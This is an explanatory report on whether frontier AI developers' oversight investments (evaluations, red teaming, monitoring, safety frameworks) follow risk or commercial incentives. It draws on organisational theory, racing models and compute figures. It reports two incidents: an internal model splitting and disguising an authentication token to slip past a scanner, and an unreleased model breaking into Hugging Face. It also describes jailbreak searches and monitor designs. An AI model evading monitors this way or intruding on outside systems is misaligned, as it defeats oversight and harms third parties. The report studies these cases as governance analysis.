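# Do AI developers' oversight investments follow risk or expected commercial growth?

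## What oversight by AI developers consists of and why its cause matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They spend computing power, staff time and money on finding out whether a model is dangerous and on monitoring what it does in use. Oversight investment means both these resources and the sales or speed that developers sometimes give up for the same purpose, by delaying a release or restricting who gets access.

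Developers largely decide how much to invest in oversight, within limits that a few laws have begun to set. People disagree about why developers start, expand or cut this work. They may be responding to dangers their tests have found, and they may also be responding to commercial scaling, meaning actual or expected growth in their customers, revenue and capital.

### Evaluation, red teaming and monitoring

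An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its staff needed to know how well Astra could turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the staff worried about contamination, meaning that Astra's training data may have contained the answers. So they built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

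Testers can easily underestimate a model's abilities in such a test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, run it at its highest settings and give it the best supporting software available. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

Red teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the flaws. A common target is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, OpenAI used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and then improved its defences against the ones they found. For Astra, it replayed those earlier jailbreaks and ran newer attackers.

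The line between red teaming and evaluation is blurry. A jailbreak found by red teamers can become a question in the next evaluation, and OpenAI counts red teaming by human experts among the ways to check an evaluation's result. Companies' terms also vary. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work into static evaluations, monitoring and "adversarial auditing". Anyone adding up a developer's spending by category should expect some of the same work to appear under different headings.

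Monitoring means checking what a model does while customers or the company's own staff are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program ran, which kept the scanner from detecting the whole token. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the person in charge of it.

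These activities happen at different stages of a model's life, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Evaluation can happen at every stage. Developers test unfinished versions during training and nearly finished ones before release, and some test again afterwards. For Astra, OpenAI added an evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Red teaming is heaviest shortly before release, although in August 2026 OpenAI also attacked its own research environments to find weak points. Monitoring is useful whenever a model can act. OpenAI now monitors models during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) whenever a sufficiently capable model has tools to use, and again when customers give Astra tools.

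### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first ones appeared in late 2023. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a first version dated 19 September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

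*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but only nine contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards, and only eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's has neither, and concentrates on matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Because the policies differ in these ways, the fact that a company has one is little evidence of what it contains.

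The following example shows how the parts of oversight fit together. Its steps follow the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, but the model, Larch, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer working under similar rules has nearly finished Larch.

Long before Larch existed, the developer's staff described a way a model could lead to disaster, in which someone with only basic technical training uses it to make a known biological weapon. From this they derived a threshold called High, which a model reaches if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. The staff can't measure that directly in a short time, so they rely on automated tests of related knowledge, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Larch scores 78% on these tests, above the warning score of, say, 70% that the staff chose in advance.

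The staff put the score in a Capabilities Report, which they submit to an internal committee of senior people (OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group). If the score were under 70%, the committee could end its review. Since it isn't, the committee can either conclude that Larch has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive investigation. It asks for the deep dive, and outside biologists find that novices with access to Larch complete laboratory steps that novices without access fail. The committee then rates Larch High.

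The developer must then protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It must also have working protections against misuse before any outsider gets access. Its engineers list the ways the harm could happen, match a safeguard to each, and decide how well each safeguard must perform. For Larch, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations about biology, and plan to vet the laboratories that want fuller access. All this goes into a second document, the Safeguards Report.

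The red teamers find a jailbreak that bypasses both the refusals and the monitor. The committee judges the safeguards insufficient, and the engineers spend three weeks on repairs. On the second attempt, the committee recommends release, with the advanced biology functions open only to vetted laboratories. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At the higher threshold, Critical, the developer would also have needed safeguards during development, whether or not it meant to sell the model. OpenAI's guideline for that level was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

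On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had confirmed this. It delayed parts of the training and the release while it strengthened its protections. On 3 September it released Astra, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

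A model is not banned for crossing a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two thresholds in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The first concerns what a model can do, and the later one concerns whether the danger that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. Under what the Forum calls an "if-then" approach, a developer strengthens its safeguards if the ability appears. The Forum claims that one advantage is that developers avoid investing in safeguards too early.

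Formally, this ties oversight to danger, but OpenAI's rules leave decision-makers some discretion. The committee makes a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on a score, and the leadership can reject its advice. A clause on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond a baseline such as competitors' released models, also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Considerations other than danger can influence any of these decisions.

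### The possible causes

Five candidates come up most often.

- Measured hazard: a developer invests because an evaluation result or an incident has shown a danger, as distinct from one that somebody has only predicted.
- Expected revenue: it invests because it expects more customers and thinks that failures, or a reputation for them, would cost it sales.
- Funding rounds: it invests because investors want reassurance before they put in money, or because their money has just made the work affordable.
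- Legal timing: it invests because a legal duty is about to take effect or a government has set a deadline.
- Competitors' conduct: it raises or lowers its safeguards because its rivals have done so.

Expected revenue and risk can rise together, because a model with more users has more chances to do harm. A developer that expands its monitoring as sales grow may therefore be responding to the risk, the revenue or both.

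### Why the cause matters

Two developers can run the same tests for different reasons, and nobody could tell the reasons from the tests alone. But the reasons can affect how much each developer tests when circumstances change. A developer that tests because it expects sales may do little testing on a model it never intends to sell. One that tests because the law requires it may stop where its legal duty ends.

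AI models have already behaved dangerously before being sold. The model that hid its token from a scanner was working inside OpenAI, and the company's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was then applying to its commercial products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, so oversight was stronger for those products at that point than inside the laboratory.

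That gap alone does not show a commercial motive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, which is a failure to measure the hazard. Whatever the cause, the remedy has to begin before there is a product. OpenAI has since moved towards that view, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

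A different worry is that a developer that cared only about compliance could do no more than the law requires. Governments have built on developers' voluntary frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names laws in California, New York and the European Union that do so. OpenAI now has one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements", and another, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law. The legal document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers models in internal use "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

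A law can widen oversight in some respects even as it narrows it in others. The legal document covers harmful manipulation, the use of models to distort people's beliefs and choices, for instance in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The legal document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

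Measured hazard is also an imperfect guide to when to invest in oversight, because a developer that waits for a bad test result will act late if it doesn't have the right test.

### Adopting a practice, paying for it and keeping to it

A developer adopts a practice when it commits to it, usually in a published document. It spends on the practice when it assigns computing power, people or time to it. It adheres to the practice when it does what it committed to, even when that is inconvenient. A developer may do some of these and not others, and each can have its own cause. For example, a company might publish a framework because a law sets a deadline, then fund more monitoring only after an incident frightens its managers.

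Adopting a framework leaves the best evidence, because frameworks are public and dated, and readers can compare successive versions. But the dates show when a company made a promise, which may be well before or after it began the promised work.

Evidence of spending is thinner and comes mostly from the developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is unusually specific, but it varies a lot between workloads and is not a share of OpenAI's total computing power. Delays also count as investment in oversight, and the same document records a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to release.

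Adherence is the hardest to see from outside. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an observer could fairly have listed monitoring among OpenAI's practices. The company did monitor, but it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and left out some other uses of models with tools. By OpenAI's own account, the problem was that its monitoring covered too little, which only someone with inside knowledge could have checked.

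Outsiders can get such knowledge in a few ways. Developers can give them access, as OpenAI did when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Court cases can also bring out information that a company would not have published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, drew attention to testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", which no framework or spending figure would have revealed.

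## What theories of organisations and incentives predict

Sociologists and economists have long studied why organisations adopt rules and why they then ignore them. Few of their theories mention AI, but each implies an order or proportion in which things should happen, so we can test it against dates and figures.

### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from bodies that an organisation depends on. Under mimetic pressure, managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

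Each pressure should produce a different pattern of adoption. If the law is the cause, several developers should adopt a practice shortly before the same deadline, whatever their test results, and the practice should cover roughly what the law covers. If imitation is the cause, one developer should adopt a practice first and others should later describe theirs in similar words, at dates unrelated to their own findings. If professional standards are the cause, developers should adopt a practice when they hire staff who ran it elsewhere, and those that hire from the same teams should test in similar ways even under different laws.

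Imitation, coercion and professional pressure can leave similar evidence. Anthropic's safety framework came first, OpenAI's followed within months, and the promises made in Seoul came later. That sequence suggests imitation, but coercive and professional pressure fit it too, since governments hosted the Seoul summit and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. A better test would be a developer that published a framework although it had made no promise to a government and faced no legal duty, because the law could hardly explain its decision.

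### Rules on display and rules in use

An organisation can copy a practice without making it work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, from what its staff do each day. They argued that structures which society regards as proper bring an organisation legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. When the rules fit the work badly, enforcing them causes trouble and dropping them loses support, so the organisation keeps them officially while its staff do what seems practical. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It depends on people inside and outside the organisation assuming that everyone is acting in good faith, so they didn't regard it as fraud.

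Their argument predicts that organisations in an industry will look alike on paper and differ much more in practice. It also predicts that they will keep their goals vague (in one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them), collect little data on results, and try to limit inspection, even by their own managers.

For AI developers, the first prediction implies that the computing power and staff time used for oversight of each model should vary more than the published frameworks do. The frameworks already vary a good deal (METR found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve), so practice would have to vary widely. Changelogs are another place to look for decoupling, because they show whether a developer admits to weakening a rule.

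OpenAI's decision to let four outside organisations examine its monitoring on site counts against the theory if the assessors can choose what to examine and publish what they find. These conditions matter because, as Meyer and Rowan observed, outside bodies such as accrediting agencies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value.

They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge, as with schools. The results of AI oversight are often hard to judge too, because nobody can directly count the disasters that a good test prevented.

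*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that regulation can reduce an organisation's control over AI. It argues that organisations respond to legal pressure by adding committees, policies and audits, which splits authority among legal, compliance, risk and technical teams and slows decisions. The paper does not test this hypothesis. It is mainly about organisations such as banks and hospitals that depend on vendors' AI, so its argument about losing control to vendors hardly applies to companies that build their own models. The argument about divided authority could still apply. If it does, a developer should take longer to stop a dangerous model after a new law takes effect, which can be measured. If the developer gets faster, the hypothesis is wrong for that developer.

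### How careful organisations drift

Oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea by studying the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and applies it to AI.

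For years, engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the burden of proof had gradually reversed, so that those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the cold could make the seals fail, but NASA went ahead.

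In what Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance, people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster until the breach seems normal. A related idea, structural secrecy, is that the division of labour and reporting chains keep safety information from people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

The usual alternative to normalisation is the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the consequences and knowingly takes the risk. A calculator should cut testing when delay becomes more expensive, for example in the week a rival releases a model. Normalisation should produce small cuts after a run of uneventful releases, with internal documents showing that staff sincerely thought the cuts were safe. If there is structural secrecy, alarming results should exist in the company before a release but be missing from what the decision-makers read. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's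 board committee twice asked for a delay suggests that at least some warnings reached people with influence there.

Barkett and colleagues believe that frontier developers already show the same pattern, and point to safety researchers who left and complained that products came first. For their historical evidence, they chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended badly, so they can't show how likely a disaster is. Other organisations may have drifted just as far without an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also cite a review of 33 studies, in industries from rail to healthcare, which found similar dynamics in every sector it covered.

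### Evidence from start-ups and financial firms

There is little direct evidence on why companies adopt AI controls, and most of it comes from companies unlike frontier developers. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) is based on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI start-ups, most of them in healthcare, business analytics or fitness. Each company had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond its second main funding round. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, direct messages and their own contacts, then coded the transcripts by theme.

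Many of the entrepreneurs valued scientific rigour, but the investors and clients they depended on often couldn't recognise it or cared more about business. So the entrepreneurs made inflated claims about their products while trying to stay rigorous in their internal work. This is decoupling in an unexpected direction, because the private work was more careful than the public message. A gap between what a developer publishes and what it does therefore doesn't by itself show that its practice is worse.

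The study also suggests that a developer preparing to raise money would publish policies and announce partnerships beforehand, and leave expensive testing until the money arrives. Start-ups need their investors, and investors who cannot judge technical work will respond to signals they understand. The effect may be weaker for frontier developers, which have more bargaining power than a start-up with a few million dollars and whose investors can afford expert advice.

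Winecoff and Watkins draw on the organisation theorist Christine Oliver, who described five increasingly resistant responses to outside pressure: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Oliver expected organisations to resist a practice more when the law compels it than when they adopt it voluntarily. The entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed, however, mostly welcomed privacy rules, which matched their own values, but had mixed views of the American process for approving medical devices. A developer may therefore do more than a law requires if its staff agree with it, but only the minimum if they dislike it.

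Financial firms are a useful comparison because they already had teams for checking risky models. McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, interviewed nine practitioners from different organisations in the British financial sector. McGee aimed to describe how firms managed AI risk and how ready they were, and nine interviews could not establish which motives are common. But McGee's review of earlier work distinguishes proactive risk management, which deals with dangers in advance, from reactive risk management, which deals with them as they appear. A proactive developer would spend on oversight before it had any bad test result, so somebody looking only for spending that follows measured hazard would wrongly conclude that danger played no part.

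Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, studied lending by simulating staff with the language model GPT-5.5. The model played four roles, from senior executive to the person in charge of a system, and applied a well-known American risk framework to difficult cases. A language model then scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff could usually turn the framework into tasks for their own role, but problems arose when a warning had to reach someone with the authority to change something. Simons and Broniatowski did not intend the simulation to predict how real employees behave, and it is very weak evidence that they behave this way. It does suggest tracing a warning through a company to see whether anyone who receives it can stop a release.

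### What three developers published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for papers on safe AI development by the frontier developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 and put each in one category.

Thirty-one papers (39%) were about enhancing human feedback, or finding better ways to train models on people's judgments. Another 19 (24%) were about interpretability, or understanding a model's internal workings, and ten (13%) were about robustness in unusual situations. Only nine (11%) were about safety evaluations, the category closest to oversight investment. The other eleven covered power-seeking and honesty (three each), safety by design and unlearning (two each), and deliberately misaligned test models (one). Two further categories,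 risks from interacting AI systems and ways of controlling an untrusted model, had no papers.

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for this work:

- Reputation: a good safety record attracts customers and talented staff, and fewer incidents mean less damage to the company's name.
- Regulation: the work may help a company to comply with current or future rules.
- Usefulness: some safety techniques also make the product better.

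The counts fit the usefulness incentive fairly well. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a model more helpful to paying customers. It helps prevent offensive replies, which is good for the developer's reputation, and it addresses a real danger. The size of that category therefore can't distinguish between these motives.

Companies' decisions about what to publish also distort the paper counts. They can publish most interpretability research without much worry, but some robustness research could help attackers get around the companies' defences. Companies may keep other work private because it would help competitors.

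Delaney and colleagues left the values of the companies' leaders and staff out of their analysis. All three companies had cited large-scale AI risks as a motive for their founding, but the researchers thought it unclear how such values would affect the choice between research areas, and they thought the companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose. Omitting values is reasonable for predicting which areas will grow, but it means the analysis compares three corporate incentives with each other and not with concern about danger.

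They forecast that work on deliberately misaligned test models, interacting AI systems and safety by design might progress slowly without outside money or effort. The count is more than two years old, and repeating it for 2025 and 2026 would test the forecast. Rapid growth in those areas without a new law, a reputational gain or a product benefit would be evidence against the incentives account.

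### Racing against rivals

Unlike those three incentives, a race can give developers a reason to cut oversight. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

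A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a more dangerous AI. Teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

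*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability.

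When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This predicts that a leader will take fewer precautions as a rival catches up and more as its lead grows, whatever its own tests show about danger. Observers can roughly check this, since benchmark scores give some idea of who is ahead.

This model's predictions depend heavily on its assumptions that safety never wins a customer, no law exists, and the race happens only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the team that ignores safety bears the risk itself, and the race takes many rounds. That model treats races with near and distant finishes separately, so a developer might change its behaviour just because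 it expects to reach the goal sooner.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if coming first brings a large enough advantage, players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. No test result would make a developer facing such an advantage slow down. OpenAI did delay Astra over its cybersecurity abilities, so the strict version of this prediction fails in that case. But a delay of a few weeks may not have weakened the company's competitive position much.

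### How a regulator would spend

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides a benchmark for what spending would look like if it tracked risk. The economist Li Gan models a regulator that divides one developer's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. It can take only a limited amount of service away from customers, and it can't delay any level of capability by more than twelve months.

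The starting shares are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, models advance from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts, while the developer's computing power doubles every six months. The hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

Here *F* is the level of capability. The first term, *h*, is the danger of spending time at that level, and the second is the danger of each increase in capability. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces all later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At the starting shares, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

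The regulator may take 11.5% of the services that customers would have received over the period, equal to about two months' worth. If it uses this allowance evenly, safety research gets 14.8% of computing power throughout, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 58%. The probability drops further if the regulator uses more of the allowance early. Among rules that take all the extra computing power from customers, the best one Gan found gives safety research more than a third of all computing power at the start and lowers this in stages to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its end point. Capability research keeps its 50%, and no milestone is late. The probability of catastrophe is then 51%, and the cumulative hazard *H* is about 0.71, roughly half its level without the rule.

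Early spending on oversight works better because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when models are still weak and computing power is scarce.

The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, that the danger ends when the final level of capability arrives, and that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. In the model, the regulator can see and enforce every allocation, and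 the developer has no aims of its own.

Even the timing in Gan's model depends on assumptions that others would make differently. Gan gives a unit of customer service the same weight at every date and makes safety learning depend on the share of computing power rather than the amount. In growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Gan discusses, a society should often shift towards safety as it grows richer. So we can't infer commercial motives just because a developer's safety share rises with its wealth, or neglect just because the share falls.

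The benchmark also indicates whether customers or capability research should give up resources for oversight. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service but keeps models on schedule, while taking it from research delays models. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they could use more than 63.5% of computing power once the final level is reached, because slowing research would then postpone a large gain for them. Below that share, research should give up some as well. The result is sensitive to the starting shares, and one developer's 2026 accounts already point towards taking computing power from research. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning held back research, while the limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions mainly affected customers.

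Gan's safety research covers more than oversight investment, and the difference affects when developers should spend. New evaluation methods and red-teaming tools can be useful for years, so it makes sense to pay for them early, but a monitor has to run for as long as the model does. If spending on monitoring follows risk, it should grow with exposure (how much and how widely people use the model).

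### Predictions for each cause

The table below applies these theories to the five possible causes. Racing and imitation have separate rows because they can have opposite effects. Three more rows cover foreseen danger, the need for legitimacy and gradual drift. The sizes in the racing and foreseen-danger rows come from the models, and the others are inferences.

| Cause | What should move first | By how much | What would count against it |
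|---|---|---|---|
| Measured hazard | A bad test result or an incident, followed by spending on that danger | Most for the models and dangers concerned, little elsewhere | Bad results with no increase, or equal increases for dangers with reassuring results |
| Foreseen danger | Safety spending, before capability rises | In Gan's main case, from over a third of computing power down to 5% by the midpoint | Spending that waits for an accident or for revenue |
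| Expected revenue | Sales forecasts and launch plans, followed by monitoring and product tests | In proportion to expected customers | Heavy spending on models the developer never plans to sell |
| Funding rounds | Published policies before the round, staff and computing power after it | A step up in spending, in line with the new money | No change around several successive rounds |
| Legal timing | A new law or deadline, followed by changes at several developers at once | Up to the legal minimum | Practices that go well beyond the law, or that appear where no law applies |
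| Competitors: racing | A rival closes the gap | Precautions shrink in proportion to the lead | Precautions that hold or grow as the lead disappears |
| Competitors: imitation | A leading developer adopts a practice | Up to the leader's level, in similar words | Followers that move with their own test results or go further than the leader |
| Need for legitimacy | Policies and committees | Large on paper, small in staff and computing power | Spending that grows with the paperwork, and inspectors who can publish freely |
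| Gradual drift | A run of releases without visible harm | Small cuts, each easy to defend | Standards that hold or tighten over many uneventful releases |

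## Measuring oversight through computing power, staff and testing time

Many of these predictions are about how much developers invest in oversight. Outsiders have three rough measures for checking them: computing power, staff, and the time testers get before a release. Developers disclose these irregularly, often as a single percentage, and readers can easily mistake which total the percentage refers to.

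### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and where its computing power goes. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

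Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power excluding what serves customers, so we can't compare it with a share of everything a company runs. For instance, Gan's model starts with 5% of all computing power going to safety research. Excluding the part that serves customers raises that to about 9%, which is higher than Anthropic's figure.

A single week is also a short time to measure. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing power and other research uses 94, including 40 for one large training run. When the run ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

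Anthropic warned against reading the share as a measure of effort because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports this. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in around a week. The computing power cost roughly $18,000, far less than a frontier training run. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the experiment was still real safety research that would make up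 very little of a company's computing use.

Safety research needs little computing power, which is a good reason for its share to be low. That is a weaker reason for the share to fall over time, because safety research also needed little computing power before the fall.

The figure also depends on what counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capability research for a different purpose, slowing AI progress by limiting the computing power spent on it. They assume companies will redescribe their work to get around a limit, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They also accept that no definition will perfectly separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't.

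Their rule makes sense for a limit, but it would understate a developer's safety work, while a developer that wants to look careful has an incentive to overstate it. If 4 units in 100 are plainly for safety and another 6 serve safety and other purposes, as better training on human feedback does, one honest accountant could report 4% and another 10%. That difference is large enough to hide most year-to-year changes. Safety work is also a broader category than oversight investment, as in Gan's model.

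News outlets disagree about what another of Anthropic's figures, 12%, measures. EconoTimes took it as the share of research computing power that went to AI-driven research, while the news site Implicator took it as safety's share of AI-driven research. These readings have quite different implications, so it's better not to rely on the figure.

### How Anthropic oversees its agents

Anthropic's figures on agents describe what its monitoring does, not the resources it uses. One system checks actions before an agent takes them and can block or change them. Of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家, which comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. Another system reads what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people.

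A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out, Anthropic's staff could plant known bad actions and count how many the system catches. Similarly, the figure of 50 may be the number of transcripts that need human review, or only the number that people have time to read.

These measures will be more useful if they are repeated over time. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If agents keep taking on more work and people still read 50 transcripts a week, human review will cover a shrinking fraction of what happens inside the company.

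### OpenAI's 20%

A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated its new monitoring at 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", a much narrower denominator. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it, which changes its weights.

The monitoring starts with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

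The requirement applies to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After its finding about Astra on 7 August 2026, OpenAI extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools.

If the covered models use 100 units of inference, monitoring adds about 20, which is one sixth of the combined 120. Its share of OpenAI's total computing power must be smaller still, because much of what the company runs is outside the monitoring system. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly reports that the 20% is relative to the monitored work, but its next sentence misstates this as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster".

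Even for a single reinforcement learning run, 20% is probably too high. In such a run, the model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then updates the weights. If the attempts take 70 of the run's 100 units of computing power, monitoring them adds 14 units, or 14%.
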